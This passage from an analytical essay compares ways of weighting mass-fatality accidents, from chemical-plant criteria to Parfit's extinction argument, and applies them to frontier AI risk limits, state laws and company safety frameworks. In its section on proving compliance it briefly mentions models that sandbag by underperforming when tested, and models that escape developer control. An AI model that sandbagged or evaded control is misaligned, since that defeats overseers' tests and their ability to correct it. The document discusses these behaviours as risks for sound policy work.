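| Deaths (N) | Highest possible weight per death | Weight with α = 1.4 | Weight with α = 2 |
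|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8,000 | 251 | 1 million |
| 80 million (1% of people) | 100 | about 1,450 | 80 million |
| 4 billion (half) | 2 | about 6,900 | 4 billion |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 1 | about 9,100 | 8 billion |

With α = 2, an accident that kills about 89,000 people counts for as much as 8 billion separate deaths, which is the ceiling, and any larger accident exceeds it. With α = 1.4, the weight reaches the ceiling at about 12 million deaths. The assumption in step 1 can fail, since a famine might make some lives worse than death, but with α = 2 the weight of an accident that kills 80 million people is 800,000 times the ceiling.

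Rheinberger and Treich describe how the American judge Richard Posner valued preventing extinction in the year 2100. He multiplied 12 billion people by $28 million each, a figure he had raised to reflect the horror of the event. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million per death, so Posner in effect gave each death in an extinction a weight of about 3.5.

### Shared fate, warnings and liability

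The fairness argument never supported extra weight, and it becomes hard to accept near extinction. Under the square-root version of Fleurbaey's rule, which favours outcomes that people share, a world where a share s of the population survives has a value of s². Killing the first 1% of 8 billion people lowers the value from 1 to 0.9801, so those 80 million deaths count as nearly 160 million. Killing the last 1% lowers it from 0.0001 to zero, so the same number of deaths counts as only 800,000. The rule discounts the last survivors because their deaths end the inequality between them and everyone else. Few people would defend that discount, and rules that depend only on each person's chance of dying avoid it.

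Slovic and his colleagues thought that accidents matter partly as warnings, but extinction would leave no one to warn. If accidents matter because people learn from them, near misses and smaller failures that reveal a danger in time should get heavy weight, including some that kill no one.

The argument from liability does get stronger. A company that kills 100 people can pay part of the damages, but if it killed everyone, no court would be left to make it pay. Insurance and the fear of lawsuits therefore can't make a company careful about this risk, so a regulator has to act beforehand. This is a reason to enforce a limit strictly, whatever exponent the criterion uses.

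### Parfit's comparison

The strongest reason to treat extinction as special concerns people who are not yet alive. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) ended his book *Reasons and Persons* by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

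His argument rests on how much time is left. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were a day, civilisation so far would have lasted a fraction of a second. A war that kills everyone would prevent nearly all of that history.

Parfit described two groups who would agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians would count the happiness future people would have had. Others care little about total happiness but value science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and they expect the highest achievements to come in later centuries.

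The utilitarian version is easy to put in numbers. Häggström's 2025 paper on the ethics of risking everything, discussed below, reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10^16 people could still live on this planet. Going from peace to the 99% war would kill 7.9 billion people, while going from there to extinction would kill the remaining 80 million and prevent the 10^16 future lives, a loss about 1.3 million times as large. Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham quotes an estimate of the same order, that the 100% war would be "something like a million times worse".

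No plausible exponent can express Parfit's view that the last 1% of deaths matter more than the first 99%. With α = 2, a war that kills 99% of people is 98% as bad as one that kills everyone. For the last 1% of deaths to matter as much as the first 99%, α would have to be about 69, and an accident that kills two people would then be as bad as 590 billion billion accidents that kill one person each. On a smooth curve in N, the last 1% of deaths add about as much harm as the 1% before them, so if Parfit is right, the true curve has a jump at extinction.

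Stefánsson's survey of definitions helps explain the mismatch. Keeney called one risk more catastrophic than another if it concentrates the same expected deaths in a larger, rarer accident, and a line with a constant exponent fits that definition. Posner defined a catastrophe as a harm so great and sudden that it seems discontinuous with what came before. On Parfit's account, extinction is a catastrophe in Posner's sense, but a power of N varies smoothly and so can't represent a discontinuity.

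The size of the jump depends on future lives being good on balance. Parfit examined a theory on which extra happy people stop adding value beyond some number in any period, while extra suffering always makes things worse. On this theory, if a large enough population had one miserable life in every ten billion, it would be better if nobody existed. He rejected the theory because he thought this conclusion absurd, but admitted he had not found one that solved all the problems he had raised.

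### Collapse with recovery, and without

Parfit's comparison also depends on the surviving 1% being able to rebuild. Let q be the chance that they never rebuild, and suppose 10^16 future lives are at stake.

- The step from peace to the 99% war costs 7.9 billion lives plus q × 10^16.
- The step from the 99% war to extinction costs 80 million lives plus (1 − q) × 10^16.

The second step is greater only if q is below one half. If the survivors would probably never recover, most of the loss has already happened once 99% are dead. Nobody has observed a global civilisation recover from such a loss, so any value for q is a judgement about how much knowledge, seed and working machinery the survivors would have.

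A slow recovery is far less serious than no recovery. If the 10^16 lives were spread evenly over a billion years, an interruption of 1,000 years would prevent 10 billion of them. That exceeds the deaths in the war but is a millionth of the loss from extinction.

People who agree on how bad extinction would be may still disagree about a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Small farming communities might survive for millions of years without science or cities. A utilitarian would judge that outcome by how many people lived in them and how happy they were. Someone who values scientific and artistic achievement might think it nearly as bad as extinction.

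The possibility of permanent collapse justifies extra weight for disasters that leave billions alive. If a war killed half of humanity and had a 1 in 10,000 chance (q) of permanently preventing recovery, the expected loss would be 10^12 future lives, or 250 times the deaths. An accident that kills 100 people at a chlorine store has no real chance of ending civilisation, so each death keeps a weight of 1. Between these extremes, the weight depends on what the disaster destroys. A war that also ruined harvests for ten years could have a much higher q than a pandemic with the same death toll. For a disaster with a million deaths, a q of 1 in 10 billion would double the weight of each death, and no analyst can tell whether the real figure is above or below that.

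### If only existing people count

Kent left open who bears the loss if future people never exist. Those who think only existing people count answer that nobody does, because a person who is never conceived has no life to lose and no complaint to make. On this view, a war that kills 99% of people takes 7.9 billion lives and killing the remaining 1% takes another 80 million, so the first loss is 99 times as great.

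Parfit himself supplied an argument that helps this position. A policy on nuclear energy changes how people live, whom they meet and therefore which children are born. If the policy causes a catastrophe centuries later, its victims would never have existed under a different policy, and as long as their lives were worth living, the choice was not worse for any of them. Parfit was sure there was an objection to such policies, but said he had not found the principle behind it.

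People who hold this view can care about the future. Kent cites British guidance on radioactive waste that requires people at any later time to be protected at least as well as people alive now. Someone could accept that rule for everyone who will in fact be born and still deny that it is good to bring more people into existence. Extinction would also be serious on this view, since it would kill everyone now alive and end whatever they hoped to pass on.

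In his work on nuclear deterrence, McMahan (1986) rejected the view that only existing people count. He argued that asking whether the living would be better off under foreign rule than dead was too narrow, perhaps mainly because it ignored the effects of nuclear war on future generations. The hardest case for the view he rejected is one in which nobody dies early. If a chemical left everyone healthy but infertile, humanity would end within about a century, and on this view the only loss would be the disappointment and lonely old age of the last generation.

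Kent thought in 2003 that too few people had debated the question to say which answer was more common. Schubert, Caviola and Faber later surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States on it for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Respondents thought that human extinction should be prevented, but not that it was uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which people could recover. More of them thought extinction uniquely bad when the question concerned an animal species. Their answers about humans are closer to the view that only existing people count than to Parfit's, though the survey cannot show that they hold that view as a principle.

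### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Another problem is that even a tiny chance of extinction produces a large number of expected deaths, and counting future generations makes that number far larger. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, multiplies a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone by 8 billion people and gets 8,000 expected deaths. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, the result is 10 billion, more than the world's present population.

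The objection to such sums is that they let the most far-fetched possibility decide everything. Häggström supposes that crossing a street has a chance above 10^-30 of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. Some estimates of the future population, which include people in other galaxies, are so large that even a 10^-30 chance of catastrophe comes to trillions of expected deaths. Anyone who took this literally could not justify crossing the street. A regulator who did so would have to give the whole safety budget to whoever described the largest disaster, even if the evidence was worthless. The multiplication also needs a defensible probability, and at 10^-20 nobody can distinguish a real danger from a mistake in the analysis.

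*Probing the Improbable* (2008), which discusses the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, tried to avoid disputes about how to combine probabilities and stakes. It took the destruction of the Earth to be at least as bad as 6.5 billion deaths, and argued that a chance p of it is at least as bad as 6.5 billion × p certain deaths, whether or not one is averse to risk. This covers people who go by the expected number of deaths and people who are more cautious than that, but not those who think very small probabilities deserve less weight than an expected value gives them.

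One reply to the objection is that the stakes are finite, and Stefánsson cites Broome's remark that we are a finite species on a finite planet. This reply removes only the most extreme cases. If 10^16 lives are at stake, a 10^-30 chance of losing them is an expected loss of a hundred-trillionth of a life, which is too small to stop people from crossing the street. But a 1 in a trillion chance is an expected loss of 10,000 lives.

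Regulators often ignore risks below some level, and extending that practice to extinction would mean ignoring small extinction risks. Stefánsson points out that small risks may add up. A regulator that ignores any chemical with a risk below 1 in a million could approve 1,000 chemicals with a risk of 1 in 10 million each, for a combined risk of about 1 in 10,000. Over time, people who use such cut-offs take more risk than they would want on reflection.

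Häggström takes the 8,000 expected deaths very seriously but does not treat the figure as decisive. He also leaves future generations out of his case, because a danger that could soon kill everyone now alive is reason enough to act.

### A separate limit on extinction

Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning puts a price on extinction. Stefánsson imagines a project that would raise world output by 0.1% and slightly raise the risk of human extinction. Anyone who goes by expected value must accept the project if the added risk is small enough. At the 7 million francs per death that Høj used, and with world output at 100 trillion francs, a one-year gain of 0.1% would justify an added extinction risk of nearly 2 in a million. If 10^16 future lives count equally, the justified risk falls to about 1.4 in a trillion.

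Some people find any such exchange unacceptable. Stefánsson points out that they would cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill, although a car might kill them. But the pedestrian chooses the risk for herself, and if she dies, other people survive to look after her children and perhaps make the road safer. Nobody can compensate for extinction or correct the decision that caused it, and almost none of those at risk would have had a say. These differences weaken the comparison and are reasons for a limit that benefits cannot override.

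The limit cannot be zero, because almost any activity has some conceivable path to disaster. Häggström discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development the "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%. Häggström declines to give his own figure but places it far above 10^-30 and far below the current risk from AI, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He warns against applying such a number to one decision at a time. If 35 separate projects each ran a 2% risk, humanity would be more likely to die out than to survive them all. A limit on extinction risk therefore has to cover the total risk from all projects, which raises the question of how to divide it among them, as Vrijling's national limit did.

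An absolute limit can also forbid something that makes people safer. Suppose a method of deflecting asteroids had a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction and removed a 1 in 100,000 chance of it. A limit of 1 in 10 million on each activity would rule the method out and leave humanity in ten times as much danger. Aaronson defends his 2% partly on such grounds, hoping that AI would protect people from other threats. A sensible limit would have to apply to the change in total risk, which requires estimating the dangers a project removes as well as those it adds.

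Most people do not seem to give extinction absolute priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, the median American respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and the median Chinese respondent at 15%. Respondents wanted governments to spend much more on prevention, but they ranked it alongside health care, poverty and education. The median respondent said the chance of extinction would have to be roughly 30% for preventing it to become the highest priority.

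### Three rules and one choice

Suppose an old dam has an even chance of failing in the next fifty years and would kill 10,000 people. Over the same period, a research programme has a small chance of killing all 8 billion. The government can afford to repair the dam or to replace the programme with a safe one, but not both. It could decide by any of three rules:

- **Neutral weight:** remove the danger with more expected deaths among people now alive. For the dam this is 5,000.
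- **Constant exponent:** do the same after squaring the death toll of each accident (α = 2).
- **Neutral weight with a limit:** first deal with any chance of extinction above 1 in a billion, then compare expected deaths.

| Chance of extinction in fifty years | Expected deaths from the programme | Neutral weight | Constant exponent | Neutral weight with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | replace programme | replace programme | replace programme |
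| 1 in 100 million | 80 | repair dam | replace programme | replace programme |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | repair dam | replace programme | repair dam |
| 1 in 100 trillion | 0.00008 | repair dam | repair dam | repair dam |

All three rules favour replacing the programme if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 1.6 million, and repairing the dam if it is below about 1 in 1.3 trillion. Between those two probabilities, which differ by a factor of 800,000, the rules do not all give the same answer. With an exponent of 1.4, the choice would switch at about 1 in 370 million.

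Counting future generations is enough to remove the disagreement between neutral weight and the steep exponent here, without giving large accidents extra weight. If the neutral rule includes 10^16 future lives, it switches at 1 in 2 trillion and gives the same answer as the exponent in every row of the table. The moral premise that matters most is therefore whether it counts as a loss if future people are never born.

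Someone who does not count future lives should use neutral weight and repair the dam when the risk to civilisation is 1 in 100 million, because the alternative would save 80 expected lives but lose 5,000. To defend the limit, they would need a further reason, such as the lack of consent. Someone who counts future lives and accepts multiplying 10^16 of them by a tiny probability does not need a separate limit, because the neutral rule is already strict. The limit suits people who count future lives but doubt that anyone should multiply such a large number by a probability that nobody can check.

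The exponent is not a good substitute for counting future lives, even though it matches the neutral rule in this one choice, because it also applies to the dam. Squaring gives the dam a badness of 50 million, so the government would repair it rather than prevent 40 million separate deaths, although a dam failure does not threaten humanity's survival.

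## Can an extended criterion be applied to AI?

California and New York treat an AI incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if it does over $1 billion of damage. HSE also chose 50 deaths for its 2001 point, but it attached a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. Neither state has set a maximum acceptable probability for the catastrophes it defines, and most AI companies have not set one for the catastrophes they define. To use an extended criterion line for AI, a regulator would have to add a probability and a slope.

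### One step for every catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of large-scale harm from a single incident. The model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people.

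New York made a similar change. The original version of the state's RAISE Act set its threshold at death or serious injury to 100 or more people, and an amendment lowered it to more than 50 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

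A definition with a single threshold at 50 deaths can be written as a disutility function that equals 0 up to 50 deaths and 1 above that. It treats an accident with 200 deaths and one with 200 million deaths alike, so if the two are equally likely, each death in the larger one has a millionth of the weight of a death in the smaller one. It also gives no weight to accidents with 50 or fewer deaths, so a thousand incidents with 40 deaths each would count for nothing, although they would kill 40,000 people.

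The step does little harm in a law about disclosure. California requires each large developer to publish a plan for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies have to comply. The figure of 50 decides which risks belong in the plan. It would be a poor limit on the risks, because a developer already above it would gain nothing by making the worst accident smaller.

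AI companies publish their own policies, usually called safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. None of the companies expressed the risk it would tolerate as a product of severity and probability.

| Text | Harm to people | Damage | Numerical limit on probability |
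|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | death or serious injury, more than 50 people | more than $1 billion | none |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | death or serious injury, more than 50 people | more than $1 billion | none |
| xAI | more than 100 deaths | more than $1 billion | none |
| OpenAI | death or grave injury, thousands of people | hundreds of billions of dollars | none |
| Google DeepMind | "severe harm", without a definition | no figure | none |

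xAI's figures covered weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, but the company had no equivalent for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to attach acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, because it regarded those thresholds as exploratory. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, but scored below 10% on defining the risk it would tolerate.

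Companies revise these documents often, and several did so during the assessment, but the general approach had not changed when Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They found that companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do before the developer must add safeguards. For example, a company might test whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, without estimating how likely anyone is to try.

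### Proposals for limits on probability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued early for stating such a probability in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a regulator might prohibit a model from raising the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. Their main argument is that a capability is only a rough indicator of danger, so companies that start from capabilities may allow much more risk in one field than in another. They also want the threshold set in advance, because a company that has just spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable.

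The paper gives no figure for AI. It reports that many regulators had copied limits from other industries, but copying does not settle where to limit large accidents, because existing limits vary widely. In a survey it cites, the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) went further towards a formula. They want developers to state the risk they tolerate as probability times severity per unit of time. Until anyone can measure severity well, they would accept a probability for a described scenario, such as a yearly chance of at most 10% that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, helps someone damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the limit through a democratic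 process, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft.

Campos and colleagues multiply probability by severity, which gives every death the same weight, so in effect they propose an exponent of 1. Ziosi and colleagues propose no criterion, since their purpose was to list unsolved problems.

Koessler and colleagues come closest to recommending extra weight for large accidents. They describe a Dutch nuclear limit, which is the limit for chemical plants in another notation, as an example of aversion to such accidents. They do not recommend its exponent for AI, but they advise a larger safety margin when the harm is more severe and harder to reverse. A safety margin allows for errors in the risk estimate, so a regulator can shrink it as estimates improve. An exponent of 2 would still give each death in a large accident more weight even if the probabilities were known exactly.

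### The extended limits beside estimates of AI risk

Extending the neutral line to everyone alive gives a limit of 1.25 × 10^-12 a year, and extending the Dutch line gives 1.6 × 10^-23. Published estimates of the risk from AI are many orders of magnitude higher. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (forecasters with strong records) gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and specialists in AI risk gave 3%.

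Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, and Aaronson's Faust parameter is 2%. Neither gives a period, so the table spreads 10% and 2% evenly over a century. Spreading the risk evenly probably understates the yearly risk Häggström has in mind, since he worries about the years before 2030.

| Source of the figure | Chance of extinction from AI per year | Multiple of the extended neutral limit |
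|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | about 5 in 100,000 | 39 million |
| Specialists, 3% by 2100 | about 4 in 10,000 | 310 million |
| Aaronson, 2% acceptable | 2 in 10,000 | 160 million |
| Häggström, at least 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 800 million |

These estimates are judgements, and the people making them disagree widely. But the superforecasters' estimate would have to be 39 million times too high for the actual risk to meet the neutral limit. The dispute about the exponent therefore has no practical effect for extinction. Anyone who takes even the lowest of these estimates seriously would have to halt the most advanced AI development under a neutral line, and a steeper line could not require more.

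Someone who rejects all the estimates still needs to show that the risk is small. Häggström thinks developers should have to show this before they deploy a model. The extended limits would make that extremely hard.

### What a developer would have to prove

An aviation regulator can compare its limit with the record of past flights. Campos and colleagues convert the American limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours into one per 114,155 plane-years. If 10,000 aircraft are in the air at any moment, they accumulate a billion flight hours in about 11 years.

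No AI model has yet caused a disaster with thousands of deaths, so there is no such record for AI. If ten developers worked for ten years without one, those 100 company-years would be enough to rule out only rates above about 3% per company per year, with 95% confidence. Even that would be weak evidence about the next model, which may be able to do things earlier models could not.

Without a record, analysts have to build an estimate from smaller steps, as engineers do for reactors. Koessler and colleagues divide a biological attack into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Separate assessors could estimate how much a model helps at each stage, which would make it harder for a company to steer the total towards the answer it wants. But errors multiply, so if five assessors are each too optimistic by a factor of three, the result is 243 times too low. The stages also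 depend on one another, because a group skilled enough to acquire a pathogen is more likely to manage the rest.

The analysis itself may also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg set out this problem in *Probing the Improbable*, their paper on the Large Hadron Collider. The chance of a catastrophe has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

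An analyst normally reports only the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is sound. Suppose a developer calculates in this way that its model has a 1 in a trillion chance of killing everyone. When the reported figure is this low, the chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens can be much larger.

1. Reviewers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious flaw.
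2. If it does, they put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000.
3. The second part is then 1 in 100 million, which is 10,000 times the developer's figure and 8,000 times the extended neutral limit.

More precise calculation would not help, because the total would hardly change even if the developer reduced its own figure from 10^-12 to 10^-20. To meet the neutral limit, the reviewers would have to believe that at most one such argument in 8 million was flawed, and nobody can claim that for arguments about a new technology.

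Independent arguments can help. If two of them each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million, and a third such argument would bring the total in the example below the limit. The safety case for the collider was similar, since physicists relied both on theory and on the survival of the Moon. For AI, however, one cause could defeat several arguments at once. A model might recognise that it is being tested and perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. That would undermine the developer's tests and any outside tests of the same kind.

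A developer therefore cannot show that it has met a limit lower than the second part of the formula, which is about 1 in 100 million a year with the figures in the example. A limit of 1 in 100,000 a year is about 1,000 times higher, but the reviewers' figures are guesses.

### A model, a company or the world

A limit must also specify whether it applies to each project or to all of them together. Häggström warned against accepting a 2% risk for each project, referring to successive releases such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 and its competitors' models. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry only about 0.06%. Nobody knows how many releases there will be, so a regulator could not fix each one's share in advance.

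A regulator can decide which dangers a limit should cover when the list is short, as it is for rocket launches. Koessler and colleagues report that American officials used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total about the same. Nobody has a complete list of dangers for AI, and Stelling and colleagues found that no company had committed to a process for finding new ones.

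Many companies avoid the question of total risk by measuring marginal risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline. If the baseline is the best model a competitor offers, each release may look harmless while total risk climbs. Suppose the rule allows each new model to be 10% riskier than the last one on the market. After 24 releases, the risk could be nearly ten times as high even though every company followed the rule. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might act recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

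A limit that applies only after a model is released would also miss part of the danger. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first.

### One release or one year

Regulators of chemical plants count accidents per year because a plant runs year after year. A company releases a model once, but the effects can last. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would suit the business cycle, but they note that a group may need several years to develop a biological weapon. With a 12-month period, a company could replace its model every year, and an attack that the first model made possible several years later would fall outside every assessment.

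The mismatch is worst when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because the company cannot recall them. An assessor would have to add up the risk over all the years in which someone might use the model. The same difficulty arose with the old dam, whose removal passed or failed depending on how the engineers spread the risk over time. For extinction, the total risk over time is what matters, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year allows a risk of about 1% over a century.

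### Benefits and consent

Like the method of deflecting asteroids, an AI model might remove more danger than it adds and still exceed a limit on added harm. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from other industries that would allow such a model. Under this principle, a new risk is acceptable if its owner reduces risk elsewhere by at least as much.

The principle is easy to abuse when the same company estimates both the new risk and the reduction. A developer can always hope that its model will cure diseases, but that is at least as hard to test before release as the danger. A regulator could reasonably give credit only for reductions supported by evidence as strong as the evidence it requires for safety.

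Koessler and colleagues report that maritime regulators set a ratio of benefit to risk by studying aviation, which has good accident statistics, and measuring aviation's benefits by company revenue. Revenue is a weak measure of AI's benefits, since a company may earn little from a scientific discovery that saves many lives. It would also leave out people who bear the risk without buying anything.

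The people exposed to AI risk have had little say in it. Häggström compares their position to that of passengers whose taxi driver offers to jump a rising bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, except that the driver at least asks them. But he accepts Hansson's point that medical consent cannot be extended to large projects, because giving each person a veto would stop all of them. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Residents near a Dutch plant could take part in their council's decision, whereas a state or national regulator of AI would accept a risk on behalf of people in every other country.

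### A limit on a million deaths, shared by ten developers

Suppose governments agreed to set a world limit on AI events that kill a million people or more, and ten companies developed the most advanced models. The limit would depend heavily on which extended line the governments used and on whether they compared AI with one plant or with an industry. The last row below is calculated as if each of Britain's roughly 1,400 hazardous sites ran exactly at the neutral line, although no real plant could kill a million people.

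| World limit on a million deaths | All AI, per year | Each of ten developers | Each release, at four a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plant on the extended Dutch line | 10^-15 | 10^-16 | 2.5 × 10^-17 |
| One plant on the extended neutral line | 10^-8 | 10^-9 | 2.5 × 10^-10 |
| 1,400 plants on the extended neutral line | 1.4 × 10^-5 | 1.4 × 10^-6 | 3.5 × 10^-7 |

If governments chose the middle row, each developer would be allowed to cause such an event at most once in a billion years. At that limit, the whole industry would cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year from events of exactly that size.

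If ten companies shared the allowance equally, an eleventh with the same share would push the total 10% over the limit, so governments would have to keep some of the allowance in reserve or cut everyone's share. A company could also double its allowance by splitting in two, as a chemical complex could under the Dutch rules, so governments would have to count companies under common ownership as one.

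Jongejan divided the Dutch transport limit into unequal shares according to the amount of hazardous material on each route. The nearest equivalent measure for AI is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. Koessler and colleagues consider compute a very imperfect indicator of risk but an easy one to measure. Dividing the limit according to compute would allow the most risk to the company with the largest models, which is probably the one that most needs restraint. A larger share makes sense for a busy chlorine route, where safety costs more, but it would reward an AI company for growing.

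Dividing by ten also assumes that each disaster involves only one company. Suppose each company also met its share of the limit for accidents with 100,000 deaths, but a single cause, such as a technique that defeats every company's safeguards, set off an accident of that size at all ten companies at once. A million people would die, but no company's figures for million-death accidents would include the event. If all ten companies were exactly at their shares of the limit and every accident with 100,000 deaths came from such a cause, events with a million deaths would be nearly twice as frequent as the neutral limit allows and about 11 times as frequent as the Dutch line allows. Finding the common causes therefore matters more when the line is steeper.

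No developer could prove that it had met the middle row either. With the reviewers' figures from the earlier example, the chance of a flawed analysis alone contributes 10^-8 a year, ten times each developer's share. A developer could pass the last row, because its share there, 1.4 × 10^-6 a year, is well above that contribution. But governments would then be accepting an average of 14 deaths a year from AI disasters of this size, and they would have to defend that figure in public.

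### Tiers, capabilities and extinction

Legislators could keep the current type of definition and add more tiers, each with its own probability. The hypothetical table below gives every death the same weight at the bottom of each tier.

| Deaths in one event | World limit on AI per year | Expected deaths, smallest event in tier | Expected deaths, largest event in tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 million | 1 in 100 | 10 | 10,000 |
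| 1 million to 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 billion or more | 1 in 100 million | 10 | 80 |

Tiers this wide repeat the fault of the single step, since an event with 999,000 deaths is as tolerable as one with 1,000. If each tier covered only a tenfold range, expected deaths at the limit would differ by at most a factor of ten within a tier, which is less than the uncertainty in any estimate of AI risk. A tiered table also lets people argue about one row at a time. Someone who thinks that a disaster with a billion deaths might end civilisation can tighten the last row without changing how the regulator treats an accident with 1,000 deaths, whereas adjusting an exponent would change every row.

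Companies can test for capability thresholds now, which is a great advantage. OpenAI, for example, set one at the point where AI delivers a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But tests cannot cover every situation in which a model will be used, and Häggström notes that users keep finding new abilities in a model for months after its release. Reaching a threshold also shows only that harm is possible, unless someone has linked the threshold to a probability of harm.

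Koessler and colleagues recommend that a regulator or company set a risk threshold, trace the ways in which a model could cause the harm, and find the capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. Companies would then base their decisions mainly on that capability threshold. Campos and colleagues add that the risk limit and the capability together determine how good the safeguards must be. If a model without safeguards would add 1 in 100,000 a year to the chance of an attack with a million deaths, and the developer's share of the risk limit is 1 in a million a year, the safeguards have to stop at least nine attacks in ten. A tester could check that target, but Stelling and colleagues found no company that had published a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse.

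This method works best for misuse, where analysts can describe the steps of an attack. It works less well for a model that escapes its developer's control, because the model's behaviour may defeat both the safeguards and the tests at once.

A separate limit on extinction needs no exponent, since the death toll is always the same. For the reasons Häggström gives, it would have to cover all developers together and the risk that builds up over the years. Choosing a figure is difficult. A limit much below 1 in 100 million a year would be lower than the risk contributed by flawed analysis in the example, so no developer could show that it had complied. At 1 in 100 million a year, the risk over a century would be about 1 in a million, a third of the chance that Compton reportedly set as his limit for the first atomic bomb test. The superforecasters' estimate is nearly 5,000 times the annual limit.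 A government that adopted this limit and believed the estimate would have to refuse new frontier models until developers produced several independent arguments that the risk was lower.
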